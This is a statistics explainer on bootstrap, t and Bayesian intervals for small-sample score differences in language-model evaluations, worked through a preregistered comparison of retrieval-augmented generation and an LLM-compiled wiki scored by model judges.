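# Bootstrap and Bayesian checks on small-sample score differences in language-model evaluations

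## Comparing judged scores on a handful of questions

Evaluators of language models often need to know which of two systems gives better answers. They put the same questions to both, and a judge scores each answer on some criterion, for instance from 1 to 10 for how closely it keeps to its sources. The judge can be a person but is often another language model, which is faster and cheaper. For each question, evaluators subtract one system's score from the other's to get a paired difference, and they usually report the mean of these differences as the main result. Good questions take expert time to write, so n, the number of questions in a comparison, can be as small as three or four.

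It is easy to read too much into a mean of three numbers, so an evaluator can add two further analyses. A bootstrap resamples the observed differences thousands of times and records how much the mean varies. A Bayesian analysis combines the differences with an explicit starting assumption about how large such differences tend to be.

Many published comparisons report no measure of uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a review by Bean and colleagues, who read 445 articles on benchmarks from six major venues and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited 628 papers and found some measure of uncertainty in between 46% and 67% of them. The omission matters because the claimed gaps are small. Anand estimated from 350,000 judgments by model judges that benchmarks of the usual length can detect differences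 of about 0.4 to 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 5, but the median improvement in 60 published claims was 0.28 points.

### What the mean difference estimates

Apart from random variation in the systems' answers, the mean score difference is a fact about the questions asked, but evaluators usually want to generalize beyond those questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions and takes the mean over that population as the target. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the broader universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because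 they also allow for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while it remains uncertain which has the higher generalized accuracy.

If the systems score $a_i$ and $b_i$ on question $i$, the paired difference is $d_i = a_i - b_i$. The observed mean $\bar d$ estimates $\mu$, the mean difference over all the questions that might have been asked.

*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compares two systems for helping a model answer questions about research papers. On three factual questions, a model judge gave the first system 9, 9 and 8 for groundedness, meaning how well an answer's claims trace back to the source material. It gave the second system 8, 6 and 6. The paired differences are +1, +3 and +2, with a mean of 2.

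Working with differences usually sharpens the comparison. If both systems find the same questions hard, their scores rise and fall together, and subtraction removes the shared part. The variance of the mean difference is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}{n},$$

so any positive covariance reduces it. For the three groundedness questions the sample variances are 0.33 and 1.33 and the covariance is 0.33, which brings the variance of the differences down from 1.67 to 1.00. Miller calls the gain "free", and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing generally.

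### Standard error, coverage and posterior

The standard error measures how far a sample mean typically falls from the population mean. We estimate it as $s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The three differences deviate from their mean by −1, +1 and 0. Their squared deviations add up to 2, and dividing by $n-1=2$ gives a variance of 1. So $s=1$, and the standard error is $1/\sqrt 3 \approx 0.58$.

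With hundreds of questions, an evaluator can go 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean and call the result a 95% confidence interval. With three questions that multiplier is far too small, because three numbers give only a rough idea of their own spread. A t interval uses a larger one, from the distribution that William Sealy Gosset of the Guinness brewery published under the name "Student". For a 95% interval the multiplier is 4.30 when n = 3 and 3.18 when n = 4. The groundedness interval is therefore

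$$2 \pm 4.303 \times 0.577 = 2 \pm 2.48,$$

or about −0.48 to 4.48. The first system won on all three questions, by two marks on average, and the interval still includes zero. With the multiplier of 1.96 it would have run from 0.87 to 3.13 and excluded zero comfortably.

That narrower interval is misleading because its coverage, or how often the method captures the true value over repeated samples, is too low. If paired differences follow a normal distribution, the t interval captures the true mean 95% of the time at any n, while the interval using 1.96 captures it only 81% of the time when n = 3 and 86% when n = 4. Judged differences are whole numbers on a short scale, so they are not exactly normal, and even the t interval's 95% coverage is approximate.

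Researchers can measure coverage by simulation because they know the true accuracy. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3, 10, 30 or 100 right-or-wrong questions and counted the intervals that contained the true accuracy. Even at 100 questions, intervals built on the 1.96 rule contained it only 92.5% of the time, short of the intended 95%.

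Coverage describes how often the method's intervals contain the true difference over many samples. It does not mean that the true difference has a 95% chance of lying between −0.48 and 4.48. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of how people read such results, reports this misreading in every population studied, including people with long experience and substantial education.

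Assigning a probability to the unknown value requires a prior, a probability distribution for that value before the data come in. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, the distribution afterwards. Suppose the unknown value is the share of all such questions on which the first system would get the higher mark, and the prior treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. If the first system wins on three questions out of three, the posterior mean is 0.80. A 95% credible interval, a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, runs from 0.40 to 0.99, and the probability that the share exceeds one half is 94%. A reader can take these as direct probabilities only by accepting the prior. Someone who began with good reason to think the systems equal would get a different posterior.

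A robustness check is a second analysis of the same data to see whether a conclusion holds under a different method or assumption. The simplest check is to leave out one question. If the score differences on four questions are +2, +1, +1 and +4, their mean is 2.0, but it falls to 1.33 without the last question. The check would therefore undermine a claim that the advantage is at least 2 points, but not a claim that it is positive.

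### A wiki against document retrieval

Those four differences also come from Cochran, whose comparison of two systems is small enough to check by hand, and its data are unusually open. The first system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It searches a collection of papers once, picks out the most relevant passages and has a language model write an answer from them. In the second system, a language model reads the papers in advance and compiles them into a cross-linked wiki. When a question arrives, a model browses the wiki page by page and then answers.

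Both systems used the same 24 papers, on AI ethics and law, climate science and precision medicine, and each answered the same 13 questions once. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all the answers and compiled the wiki. Two models from other companies judged the answers, GPT-5.4 as primary judge and Gemini 2.5 Pro as second judge. For each question, the two answers were labeled A and B in random order, so neither judge knew which system had produced which answer. The rubric had four criteria, each scored from 1 to 10, and described what earns a 1, a 5 and a 10.

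Cochran registered three predictions on the Open Science Framework, a public archive that timestamps research plans. The first was that the wiki would take many tokens to build but few to query. It used about 21 times as many tokens per question as RAG, which refuted the prediction without judges. The other two predictions rest on judged scores.

The synthesis prediction was that, on four questions whose answers must combine several papers, the wiki would beat RAG by a mean of at least 2.0 points on both structure (a unified account rather than stitched fragments) and cross-paper mapping (connecting findings from two or more papers). The prediction counted as supported if both mean differences reached that threshold, weakly supported if both were positive but at least one fell short, and refuted if either was negative. The groundedness prediction was that RAG would score at least as well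 as the wiki on average across the three factual questions.

Under a further rule, if the two judges' marks for any answer differed by more than 2 points on a criterion, the average of their marks would replace the primary judge's marks on that criterion. This happened on all four criteria, so both predictions are tested using the averages. The plan had called for the second judge to mark only three questions, but Cochran extended this to all 13 and disclosed the change.

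Each difference in the table is the predicted leader's score minus the other system's score. That means wiki minus RAG for structure and mapping, and RAG minus wiki for groundedness. The formulas above give the standard errors and t intervals from these differences.

| Criterion | Marks used | Paired differences | Mean | Standard error | 95% t interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure (n = 4) | Primary judge | +2, +1, +1, +4 | +2.000 | 0.71 | −0.25 to 4.25 |
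| Structure (n = 4) | Judge average | +1, +0.5, +1.5, +3.5 | +1.625 | 0.66 | −0.47 to 3.72 |
| Cross-paper mapping (n = 4) | Primary judge | +8, +2, +6, +9 | +6.250 | 1.55 | 1.32 to 11.18 |
| Cross-paper mapping (n = 4) | Judge average | +7.5, +3, +7, +9 | +6.625 | 1.28 | 2.55 to 10.70 |
| Groundedness (n = 3) | Primary judge | +1, +3, +2 | +2.000 | 0.58 | −0.48 to 4.48 |
| Groundedness (n = 3) | Judge average | +2, −1.5, +1.5 | +0.667 | 1.09 | −4.04 to 5.37 |

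Structure missed its threshold by 0.375 on the averaged marks, so the synthesis prediction was weakly supported. On the primary judge's marks alone, structure scored exactly +2.0, and the prediction would have been fully supported. Groundedness passed with +0.667, although on one question the second judge put the wiki six points ahead while the primary judge put RAG three points ahead.

The mapping intervals extend past 9, the largest difference possible on a scale from 1 to 10, because the t formula doesn't account for the scale's limits. Pairing helped less than it normally does. The primary judge gave the wiki a 9 for structure on all four questions, so there was no shared variation for subtraction to remove. On mapping, the covariance was slightly negative, which made the paired standard error (1.55) larger than the unpaired one (1.35). Four questions are too few to tell whether this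 pattern would hold with more questions.

The population these questions represent is also unclear. Cochran built the question set to probe the wiki's supposed strengths, and before the run labelled all four synthesis questions as favouring the wiki and all three factual ones as favouring RAG. So each mean estimates, at best, a difference on the kind of question Cochran expected the leading system to win. The wiki's answers were also nearly twice as long, averaging 740 words to RAG's 385. A longer answer has more room for structure and for links between papers, and intervals computed from the marks cannot separate that advantage from better synthesis.

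### How far the registration binds

Registering a plan stops a researcher from moving the thresholds after seeing the results, but only if the results do not yet exist. Under the registered plan, neither system's run over the 13 questions would begin before the registration was accepted. But the wiki run began 77 minutes before the registration timestamp and ended 13 minutes after it. The RAG run began three minutes after registration, and the judging began 44 minutes after it.

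Cochran reports the breach, says that it weakens the claim to preregistration, and concedes that nobody can rule out incidental exposure to the wiki's answers. But the timestamps limit the possible damage. The questions and rubric were fixed some 43 hours before the wiki run and did not change, and no judge had marked anything when the thresholds became public. Someone who had read the early wiki answers could have guessed that the wiki would do well on synthesis, but could not have tuned the +2.0 threshold to the marks, because there were none yet.

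### Why means and not significance tests

The registered rules compare means with thresholds and use no significance test. Cochran's reasons in the plan were that n is small and that scores from language models do not have independent, identically distributed errors.

With only three or four questions, it is hard to show that one system is better than another. If two systems were equally good, a given one would win three out of three questions with probability 1/8 and four out of four with probability 1/16. A test that counts only wins therefore cannot reach the conventional 5% level, even if one system wins every question. The t interval can exclude zero at n = 3, but only if the mean difference is at least about two and a half times the standard deviation of the differences. For the primary judge's groundedness marks, the mean is only twice the standard deviation, so the interval includes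 zero. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a software package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

The second reason would also apply with more questions. Every formula above treats the questions as independent draws. When questions come in related groups, the true standard error can be much larger than the formulas give. Miller found it was three times as large on one reading test with many questions per passage. A shared model judge can also bias the scores. If it favours a certain style, it does so on every question, and averaging over more questions doesn't remove the bias. In simulations, Arawjo found that tests run directly on model judges' marks produce too many false positives. For most agreement measures on rating-scale data, the risk was highest when the judge and humans agreed at levels that researchers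 usually call "almost perfect".

Comparing a mean with a threshold avoids claiming an error rate that the data cannot support, but the rule still has an error rate. If RAG and the wiki were exactly equal on groundedness, and chance favoured neither, RAG would meet its threshold of 0 at least half the time. That may be acceptable for a prediction of "no worse", but it makes a pass weak evidence. The result at the +2.0 threshold is also sensitive to small changes in marking, because with four questions and whole-number marks the mean moves in steps of 0.25. One mark less for the wiki on one answer would have changed the primary judge's structure result from "supported" to "weakly supported".

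Cochran registered the bootstrap and the Bayesian model as robustness checks on these means. The bootstrap was to give a 95% interval from 10,000 resamples. Under the plan, a result would count as "strongly corroborated" only if the Bayesian model gave a posterior probability of at least 0.95 that the true mean difference reached its threshold, which was +2.0 for the synthesis criteria and 0 for groundedness. Neither check could overturn a verdict, so the groundedness prediction still counts as supported even though its posterior probability, on the averaged marks, was well below 0.95.

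## The percentile bootstrap interval and how often it misses

The first of Cochran's two robustness checks was a percentile bootstrap interval. Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979 as a more general relative of the jackknife, an older method that leaves out one observation at a time. To see how much a mean difference depends on the choice of questions, an evaluator would ideally write many new sets of questions, run both systems on each set and compare the means, but that is far too expensive. In a bootstrap, the evaluator instead treats the observed differences as the whole population and draws new sets of differences from them.

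For n paired differences, the procedure is:

1. Draw n differences at random from the observed ones, putting each back before drawing the next. This gives a resample, in which some differences usually appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the mean of the resample.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times (10,000 in Cochran's plan).
4. Sort the means and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% percentile bootstrap interval.

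### Listing every resample

With three questions there is no need for random draws. Each of the three places in a resample can hold any of three differences, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ordered resamples, all equally likely. For the primary judge's groundedness differences of +1, +3 and +2, their means are:

| Mean of resample | 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
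| Number of resamples | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

A mean of 1 occurs only when all three draws are +1, which has probability 1/27, or 3.7%. That is more than the 2.5% to be discarded, so the interval starts at 1. By the same argument it ends at 3, which matches the interval Cochran published.

The argument applies to any three differences, because the lowest one always has at least a 3.7% chance of being drawn all three times. At n = 3, the 95% percentile bootstrap interval therefore runs from the lowest observation to the highest. On the averaged marks, the groundedness differences are +2, −1.5 and +1.5, so the interval runs from −1.5 to +2. A 93% or 99% interval would have the same endpoints.

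With four questions there are 256 ordered resamples, and the most extreme are rare enough to fall outside the interval, which leaves out 2.5% at each end. The primary judge's differences for cross-paper mapping are +2, +6, +8 and +9. One resample has four +2s, and four have three +2s and the +6, with a mean of 3. These five make up 1.95% of the total. The next four, with three +2s and the +8, have a mean of 3.5 and bring the running total to 3.5%, so the interval starts at 3.5. At the top, one resample has a mean of 9, four have a mean of 8.75 and six have a mean of 8.5. The 2.5% mark falls among those six, so the interval ends at 8.5.

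Ties change the count. On structure, the primary judge's differences are +2, +1, +1 and +4. Half of them are +1, so a resample consists entirely of +1s with probability 1/16, or 6.25%, and the interval starts at the lowest observation after all. Exact counting reproduces all six of the published intervals:

| Criterion | Marks used | Mean | Bootstrap interval | Width relative to t interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
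| Structure (n = 4) | Primary judge | +2.000 | 1.00 to 3.25 | 0.50 |
| Structure (n = 4) | Judge average | +1.625 | 0.75 to 2.88 | 0.51 |
| Cross-paper mapping (n = 4) | Primary judge | +6.250 | 3.50 to 8.50 | 0.51 |
| Cross-paper mapping (n = 4) | Judge average | +6.625 | 4.13 to 8.50 | 0.54 |
| Groundedness (n = 3) | Primary judge | +2.000 | 1.00 to 3.00 | 0.40 |
| Groundedness (n = 3) | Judge average | +0.667 | −1.50 to 2.00 | 0.37 |

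Five of these six intervals exclude zero, whereas only the two mapping intervals did so with the t formula. But excluding zero can be weak evidence of a difference when n = 3, because the bootstrap interval does so whenever all three differences have the same sign. If two systems were equally good and never tied, that would happen one time in four. The primary judge's groundedness interval, from 1 to 3, excludes zero because RAG won on all three questions, which the scores already showed.

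### What 10,000 resamples add

Random resampling approximates the full list when it is too long to write out. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use. With about 15,000, there is a 95% chance that an endpoint cuts off between 2.25% and 2.75% of the means. The aim is for two people who analyse the same data to get nearly the same interval.

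For three or four questions, 10,000 resamples are more than enough. With three questions, a resample of three +1s should occur about 370 times. The lower endpoint of the groundedness interval would move only if that resample occurred fewer than 250 times, which is more than six standard deviations below expectation. With four questions, each endpoint has roughly a one in 10,000 chance of differing from the exact count's.

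Resampling adds no new information about the systems. If order is ignored, three differences allow only 10 distinct resamples and four allow 35, so the same few combinations keep recurring. A million resamples would again give an interval of 1 to 3. The resampled means also centre on the sample mean rather than the true mean. If the three questions happened to favour RAG more than is typical, the whole bootstrap distribution is too high, and more resampling cannot correct it.

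### A ceiling on coverage

Every resampled mean lies between the lowest and highest observed difference, so the interval does too. This limits how often the interval can contain the true mean difference $\mu$.

Suppose that differences vary continuously, and that a randomly chosen question has probability $p$ of giving a difference below $\mu$. An interval inside the range of the data can contain $\mu$ only if at least one observed difference is below $\mu$ and at least one is above it. It must miss if all n are below, which has probability $p^n$, or if all n are above, which has probability $(1-p)^n$. The sum of these two probabilities is smallest when $p = 1/2$, so

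$$\text{coverage} \;\le\; 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n \;\le\; 1 - 2^{1-n}.$$

Coverage can be at most 75% with three questions, 87.5% with four and 93.75% with five, so 95% coverage is possible only with six or more.

At n = 3 the interval is the range of the data, so the middle expression gives its actual coverage, which is 75% for a symmetric continuous distribution. Coverage is lower for skewed distributions. In an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, 63% of values are below the mean, and coverage is 70%. At n = 4 the interval usually stops short of the extreme observations, so its coverage also falls below the ceiling. The counting rule gives about 80% for normally distributed differences.

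Whole-number marks allow an exception, because an observed difference can equal the true mean exactly. Suppose the difference is −1 on a quarter of all questions, 0 on half and +1 on a quarter, so the true mean is 0. With three questions, the interval misses only if all three differences are +1 or all three are −1. This happens 3.1% of the time, so coverage is 96.9%. But in one sample out of eight, all three differences are 0. The interval then runs from 0 to 0 and counts as covering the true mean, even though three questions are too few to be certain of it.

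The exception also depends on the proportions. If they are 20%, 50% and 30%, the true mean is 0.1, so the interval now misses when all three differences are 0 or below, and coverage drops to 63%. Discrete marks help when the two systems are exactly equal and often tie, but when there is a small real difference between the systems, they can push coverage well below the ceiling for continuous data.

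### Why the interval is too narrow

The ceiling stops mattering after a handful of questions, but percentile intervals remain too short at much larger sample sizes. Hesterberg gives two reasons, the first of which is the divisor used for the variance. The usual formula divides by n − 1 because observations lie closer to their own mean than to the population's. The bootstrap treats the sample as the population, so it effectively divides by n. For the groundedness differences of +1, +3 and +2, this gives a variance of 2/3 instead of 1. The standard deviation of the 27 resampled means is therefore 0.47, while the usual standard error is 0.58.

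The other reason is that the percentile method doesn't allow for a poorly estimated spread. Taking the middle 95% of a roughly normal set of means is like using a multiplier of 1.96, whereas the t interval at n = 3 uses 4.30.

If the resampled means are approximately normal, the two effects multiply, and the percentile interval's width as a fraction of the t interval's is

$$\frac{1.96}{t_{n-1}}\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}},$$

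where $t_{n-1}$ is the t multiplier. The table gives this fraction, with the resulting coverage when differences are normally distributed. The coverage figures for n = 3 and n = 4 follow from the exact counting rules. Those from n = 5 upward come from Hesterberg's normal approximation, which is slightly generous to the percentile interval.

| n | Width relative to t interval | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
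|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.53 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 93% |
| 40 | 0.96 | 94% |

The approximation is good even for very few questions. At n = 3, the exact ratio is between 0.35 and 0.40 for any three numbers that are not all equal. Cochran's four-question intervals have ratios between 0.50 and 0.54.

### Coverage in simulations

Hesterberg simulated seven interval methods on normal populations, the easy case for a t interval, and on exponential populations, with samples of 5 or more observations. For nearly every sample size he drew 10,000 samples, with 10,000 resamples of each for the bootstrap methods. On normal data the percentile interval did poorly in small samples and the t interval did very well. On exponential data every method too often produced intervals that lay entirely below the true mean. The t interval was more accurate than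 the percentile interval up to n = 34, and less accurate from n = 35 onward.

Hesterberg calls the usual practice of using the bootstrap for small samples and standard formulas for large ones "backward". For the mean of an exponential distribution, the percentile interval needed about 2,400 observations to bring the error rate on each side to within 10% of the intended 2.5%, while the t interval needed about 4,800. The percentile interval partly adjusts for skewness, which helps in large samples, but in small samples it is too narrow, and this outweighs the benefit of the adjustment.

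Many benchmarks record only whether each answer is right. Bowyer and colleagues tested bootstrap intervals, each built from 10,000 resamples, on simulated benchmarks of this kind with 3 to 100 questions. In small samples, coverage was well below the intended level, both for one model's accuracy and for paired comparisons of two models. The intervals were also wider than they needed to be for the coverage they achieved.

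With three questions, we can calculate the coverage of the 95% interval exactly. If a model gets all three right, every resample has a mean of 1, and the interval runs from 1 to 1. If it gets all three wrong, the interval runs from 0 to 0. Any mixed result gives an interval from 0 to 1. A true accuracy $\theta$ strictly between 0 and 1 is therefore covered only when the result is mixed, which has probability $1-\theta^3-(1-\theta)^3$. Bowyer and colleagues drew their true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, and the average coverage over that range is 50%.

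The Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage at every sample size, but the design of the main simulation made this almost inevitable. The simulation drew the true accuracies from a uniform distribution, in which all accuracies are equally likely, and the Bayesian analysis used that same distribution as its prior. When the true values come from the prior, a 95% credible interval contains them 95% of the time on average, regardless of the number of questions.

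Bowyer and colleagues therefore reran the simulation, keeping the uniform prior in the analysis but drawing the true accuracy from a distribution concentrated around 0.5, 0.83 or 0.17. They also tried fixed accuracies of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. With the concentrated distributions, the Bayesian intervals for a single model were too wide at small n, but this problem faded fairly quickly as n grew. Intervals that are too wide are the safer error, but a mismatched prior can also make coverage too low. With three questions, exact calculation gives the uniform-prior interval a coverage of 100% if the true accuracy is 0.5, 99% if it is 0.8 and only 86% if it is 0.95. The percentile bootstrap's coverage for the same three accuracies is 75%, 48% and 14%. The matching prior explains why the Bayesian intervals looked almost perfect in the original simulation, but they would have outperformed the bootstrap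 without it.

Arawjo ran a broader comparison of intervals for right-or-wrong scores, continuous scores between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5. Some of the data came from artificial distributions, including deliberately awkward ones, and some from random subsets of real benchmark results. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost every case. In paired comparisons of right-or-wrong scores, no bootstrap method reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items and recommends a Bayesian interval for paired ratings. For paired right-or-wrong scores, Arawjo recommends a simple formula by Bonett and Price, which had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. The paired results rest on 300 simulated datasets per condition, so each coverage estimate near 95% has a standard error of about 1.3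 percentage points. That is too coarse to separate methods that performed similarly, but it does not undermine the overall finding that bootstrap intervals are too narrow.

The 15-item minimum in Arawjo's software is partly a convention, since the study's guarantees had to stop at some size. It also has some support from the simulations, where false positives were hardest to control at 15 items without losing the power to detect real differences. An evaluation with 14 items is hardly worse than one with 15, but Cochran's verdicts are based on three and four questions, and even the full set of 13 would be below the minimum.

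Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, studied measures of how well a model sorts texts into categories, with samples of 10 to 250 and true success rates from 0.5 to 0.95. The percentile bootstrap and the 1.96 rule were the least accurate methods, with coverage sometimes far below 95%. To fix this, Anglin adds one or two imaginary successes and as many imaginary failures before resampling. If a classifier gets 10 out of 10 texts right, the ordinary bootstrap interval runs from 1 to 1, but adding one success and one failure widens it to 0.75 to 1.

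These pseudo-counts improved coverage in Anglin's simulations, but they are hard to apply to judged differences on a 10-point scale. The counterparts of a success and a failure would be differences of +9 and −9, and those two values would outweigh three real ones. Smaller values would distort the interval less, but with so few questions, the choice of values would largely determine the interval.

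### Other kinds of bootstrap

Some alternatives to the plain percentile interval correct for skewness, but with three questions they either stay inside the range of the data or fail in other ways.

The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) interval replaces the 2.5% and 97.5% cut-off points with ones that allow for bias and skewness. Its endpoints still come from the same list of resampled means, so the coverage ceiling still applies. Hesterberg notes that BCa does not adjust for the narrowness of small-sample intervals, and Arawjo found it too narrow, along with other variants.

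Hesterberg's "expanded" percentile interval adjusts for narrowness by discarding less than 2.5% of the means from each end. This works much better in moderately small samples but remains poor at n = 5, and it cannot help at n = 3. There the formula discards less than one ten-millionth of the means from each end, but the list of resamples shows that the plain interval already extends to the lowest and highest observations, so it cannot get any wider.

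In the Bayesian bootstrap, each observation gets a random weight instead of appearing a whole number of times, and the analyst records the weighted mean. The method is called Bayesian because the weights can be interpreted as draws from a posterior. The weighted mean also stays within the range of the data, and it rarely comes near the ends. For groundedness differences of +1, +3 and +2, the interval runs from 1.22 to 2.78, which is even shorter than the ordinary bootstrap interval. Arawjo's tests of the bootstrap included this version and reached the same general conclusion about it.

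The smoothed bootstrap adds a little random noise to every value drawn, so resampled means can fall outside the observed range. Hesterberg gives an amount of noise that exactly offsets the division by n. With that amount, the groundedness interval is about 0.88 to 3.12, nearly the same as the one from the 1.96 rule, because the noise does not correct for the missing t multiplier. In Arawjo's simulations, which had larger samples, a smoothed bootstrap was the only version to hold its intended coverage on continuous scores and ratings. But its intervals became too wide as n grew, and Arawjo does not recommend it as a general rule.

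The bootstrap-t did best in Hesterberg's simulations. For each resample, the analyst subtracts the original mean from the resample's mean and divides the difference by the resample's own standard error. The quantiles of these ratios replace the multipliers from the t table. On normal data the method did extremely well even in very small samples, and on exponential data it was the most accurate of the seven methods.

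Those populations were continuous and the samples had at least five observations. With three questions the method gives no usable interval. A resample of three +1s has no spread, so its standard error is zero and the ratio is infinite. This happens 3.7% of the time at each end, more than the 2.5% to be discarded, so the 95% interval runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. With four questions the interval is finite but erratic. For the primary judge's mapping differences of +2, +6, +8 and +9, full enumeration gives −6.1 to 9.3, although the wiki won on all four questions. The lower limit is far below zero because resamples made up of +8s and +9s have little spread and therefore tiny standard errors.

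### The case for the bootstrap

One advantage of the bootstrap is that it works for almost any statistic. A mean has a simple standard error, but an evaluator may want an interval for a median, a ratio of costs or an F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error. The bootstrap needs only a program that can recalculate the statistic for each resample. The interval may still be too short. Bowyer and colleagues found that the coverage of bootstrap intervals for F1 scores was consistently lower than intended, while Bayesian intervals stayed close to their intended coverage. The bootstrap does not have this advantage for a mean of paired differences, the quantity in Cochran's predictions, because the t formula is available.

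Percentile intervals also stay within the limits of the scale. The mapping interval runs from 3.50 to 8.50, whereas the t interval extends past the end of the scale. The t interval had a similar problem when Bowyer and colleagues used it to compare two models' accuracies on right-or-wrong questions. Its coverage was better than that of the 1.96 rule, but at small n the intervals were more than 1 wide, for a difference that can only lie between −1 and 1. Such a wide interval is not very informative, but it reflects how little a few questions can establish. The bootstrap interval looks more informative because it cannot extend beyond the differences observed in the sample.

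Evaluations often have a nested structure, such as several questions about each document. The bootstrap can account for this if the evaluator resamples whole groups, and the relevant sample size is then the number of groups. *ChainCheck* (2026) treats the resulting interval as informative only with at least 20 effective groups. The effective number is lower than the actual number when groups differ in size.

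Resampling separately within each group makes the narrowness worse, because the shortfall depends on the size of each group, not on the total. Hesterberg describes a British survey of welfare cheating with two people in each stratum, where the bootstrap would have understated the standard error by a factor of √(1/2), or about 29%, however many strata there were. Cochran's four synthesis questions also fall into two types, with two questions in each. Resampling within the types would shorten the primary judge's mapping interval from 3.50–8.50 to 4.00–8.50 without adding any evidence.

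The most common argument for the bootstrap is that it does not require normal data. With hundreds of observations, that is a considerable strength. Hesterberg gives the example of 1,664 telephone repair times with a long right tail. A t interval would fall entirely below the true mean 39% more often than it should, and a percentile interval would do so 28% more often than it should, which is better but still bad. A sample that large gives a fair picture of the population's shape.

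Three differences are too few to represent the population of possible questions. Bootstrapping them assumes that every question anyone might have asked would give a difference of +1, +2 or +3, in equal proportions. This assumption is stronger and less believable than normality. Hesterberg suggests that for the very smallest samples it may be better not to bootstrap at all, and to assume something about the population's shape instead. The coverage ceiling supports the same conclusion, because an interval with 95% coverage at n = 3 has to extend beyond the observed differences, and the differences alone cannot determine how far. The t interval sets this distance by assuming a normal distribution. In a Bayesian model, the evaluator can also state in advance how large a difference is plausible.

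## A Bayesian model of the difference with normal and half-normal priors

Cochran's second robustness check was a Bayesian model of this kind:

$$d_i \sim \mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2), \qquad \mu \sim \mathcal N(0,\,4^2), \qquad \sigma \sim \text{HalfNormal}(4).$$

The first part is the likelihood, under which each paired difference $d_i$ is a draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. As before, $\mu$ is the true mean difference, and $\sigma$ measures how much the difference varies between questions. The other two parts are the priors.

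### What the priors assert

The prior on $\mu$ is centred on 0, so it favours neither system. It gives a 68% chance that the true mean difference is within 4 points of zero and a 95% chance that it is within 7.8. Before any judging, there is a 31% chance that the predicted leader's true advantage is at least 2 points. The prior puts 2.4% of its probability on means beyond ±9, the largest differences the scale allows.

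A half-normal distribution is a normal distribution centred on zero with its negative half removed. With a scale of 4, its median is 2.7, and it gives about a 20% chance that $\sigma$ is below 1 and a 5% chance that it is above 7.8. Small values are the most plausible, but the prior still gives substantial probability to systems whose relative performance varies widely between questions.

Together, the two priors imply about a 10% chance that any single difference falls outside the possible range, so they are loose for a 10-point scale.

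### Standard deviation or variance

Cochran writes the prior on $\mu$ as N(0, 4), which is ambiguous because the 4 could be the variance or the standard deviation. Statisticians often put the variance second, as Cochran does in the likelihood, N($\mu$, $\sigma^2$). If the prior follows the same convention, its standard deviation is 2.

The published results show that the 4 in the normal prior is a standard deviation, not a variance. The primary judge's marks for cross-paper mapping have a sample mean of +6.25 and a published posterior mean of +5.060. Numerical integration gives a posterior mean of +5.07 if the 4 is a standard deviation, but only +2.86 if it is a variance. If the 4 in the half-normal prior is a variance as well, the result is +3.7, still far below the published value.

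The software supports the same conclusion. Cochran's command for reproducing the analysis sets an option for PyTensor, which handles the numerical computation for PyMC, a Python library for Bayesian models. In PyMC, the sigma of a normal distribution is its standard deviation, and the sigma of a half-normal is the standard deviation of the normal distribution before the negative half is removed.

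### Shrinkage when the spread is known

Suppose for a moment that $\sigma$ is known. The sample mean $\bar d$ then has variance $\sigma^2/n$, and the prior has variance 16. Bayes' rule weights each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The posterior mean is therefore an average of 0 with weight $1/16$ and $\bar d$ with weight $n/\sigma^2$, which simplifies to

$$E[\mu \mid \sigma, d] = \bar d \times \frac{16}{16+\sigma^2/n}.$$

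The fraction is always below 1, so the estimate moves from the sample mean towards zero, an effect called shrinkage. Shrinkage is stronger when the differences are few and vary widely, and slight otherwise. The posterior variance is $16(\sigma^2/n)$ divided by $16+\sigma^2/n$.

For the primary judge's groundedness differences of +1, +3 and +2, the posterior depends on $\sigma$ as follows:

| Assumed σ | Posterior mean of μ | Posterior standard deviation of μ | Probability that μ ≥ 0 |
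|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 0.57 | 0.9997 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 1.59 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 2.34 | 0.71 |

The posterior mean changes only moderately down the table, but the probability that RAG is at least as well grounded falls from near certainty to 71%. Most of the uncertainty about this conclusion comes from uncertainty about $\sigma$.

### Averaging over an unknown spread

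Since three differences cannot pin $\sigma$ down, the model averages over every possible value, weighting each by its own posterior probability:

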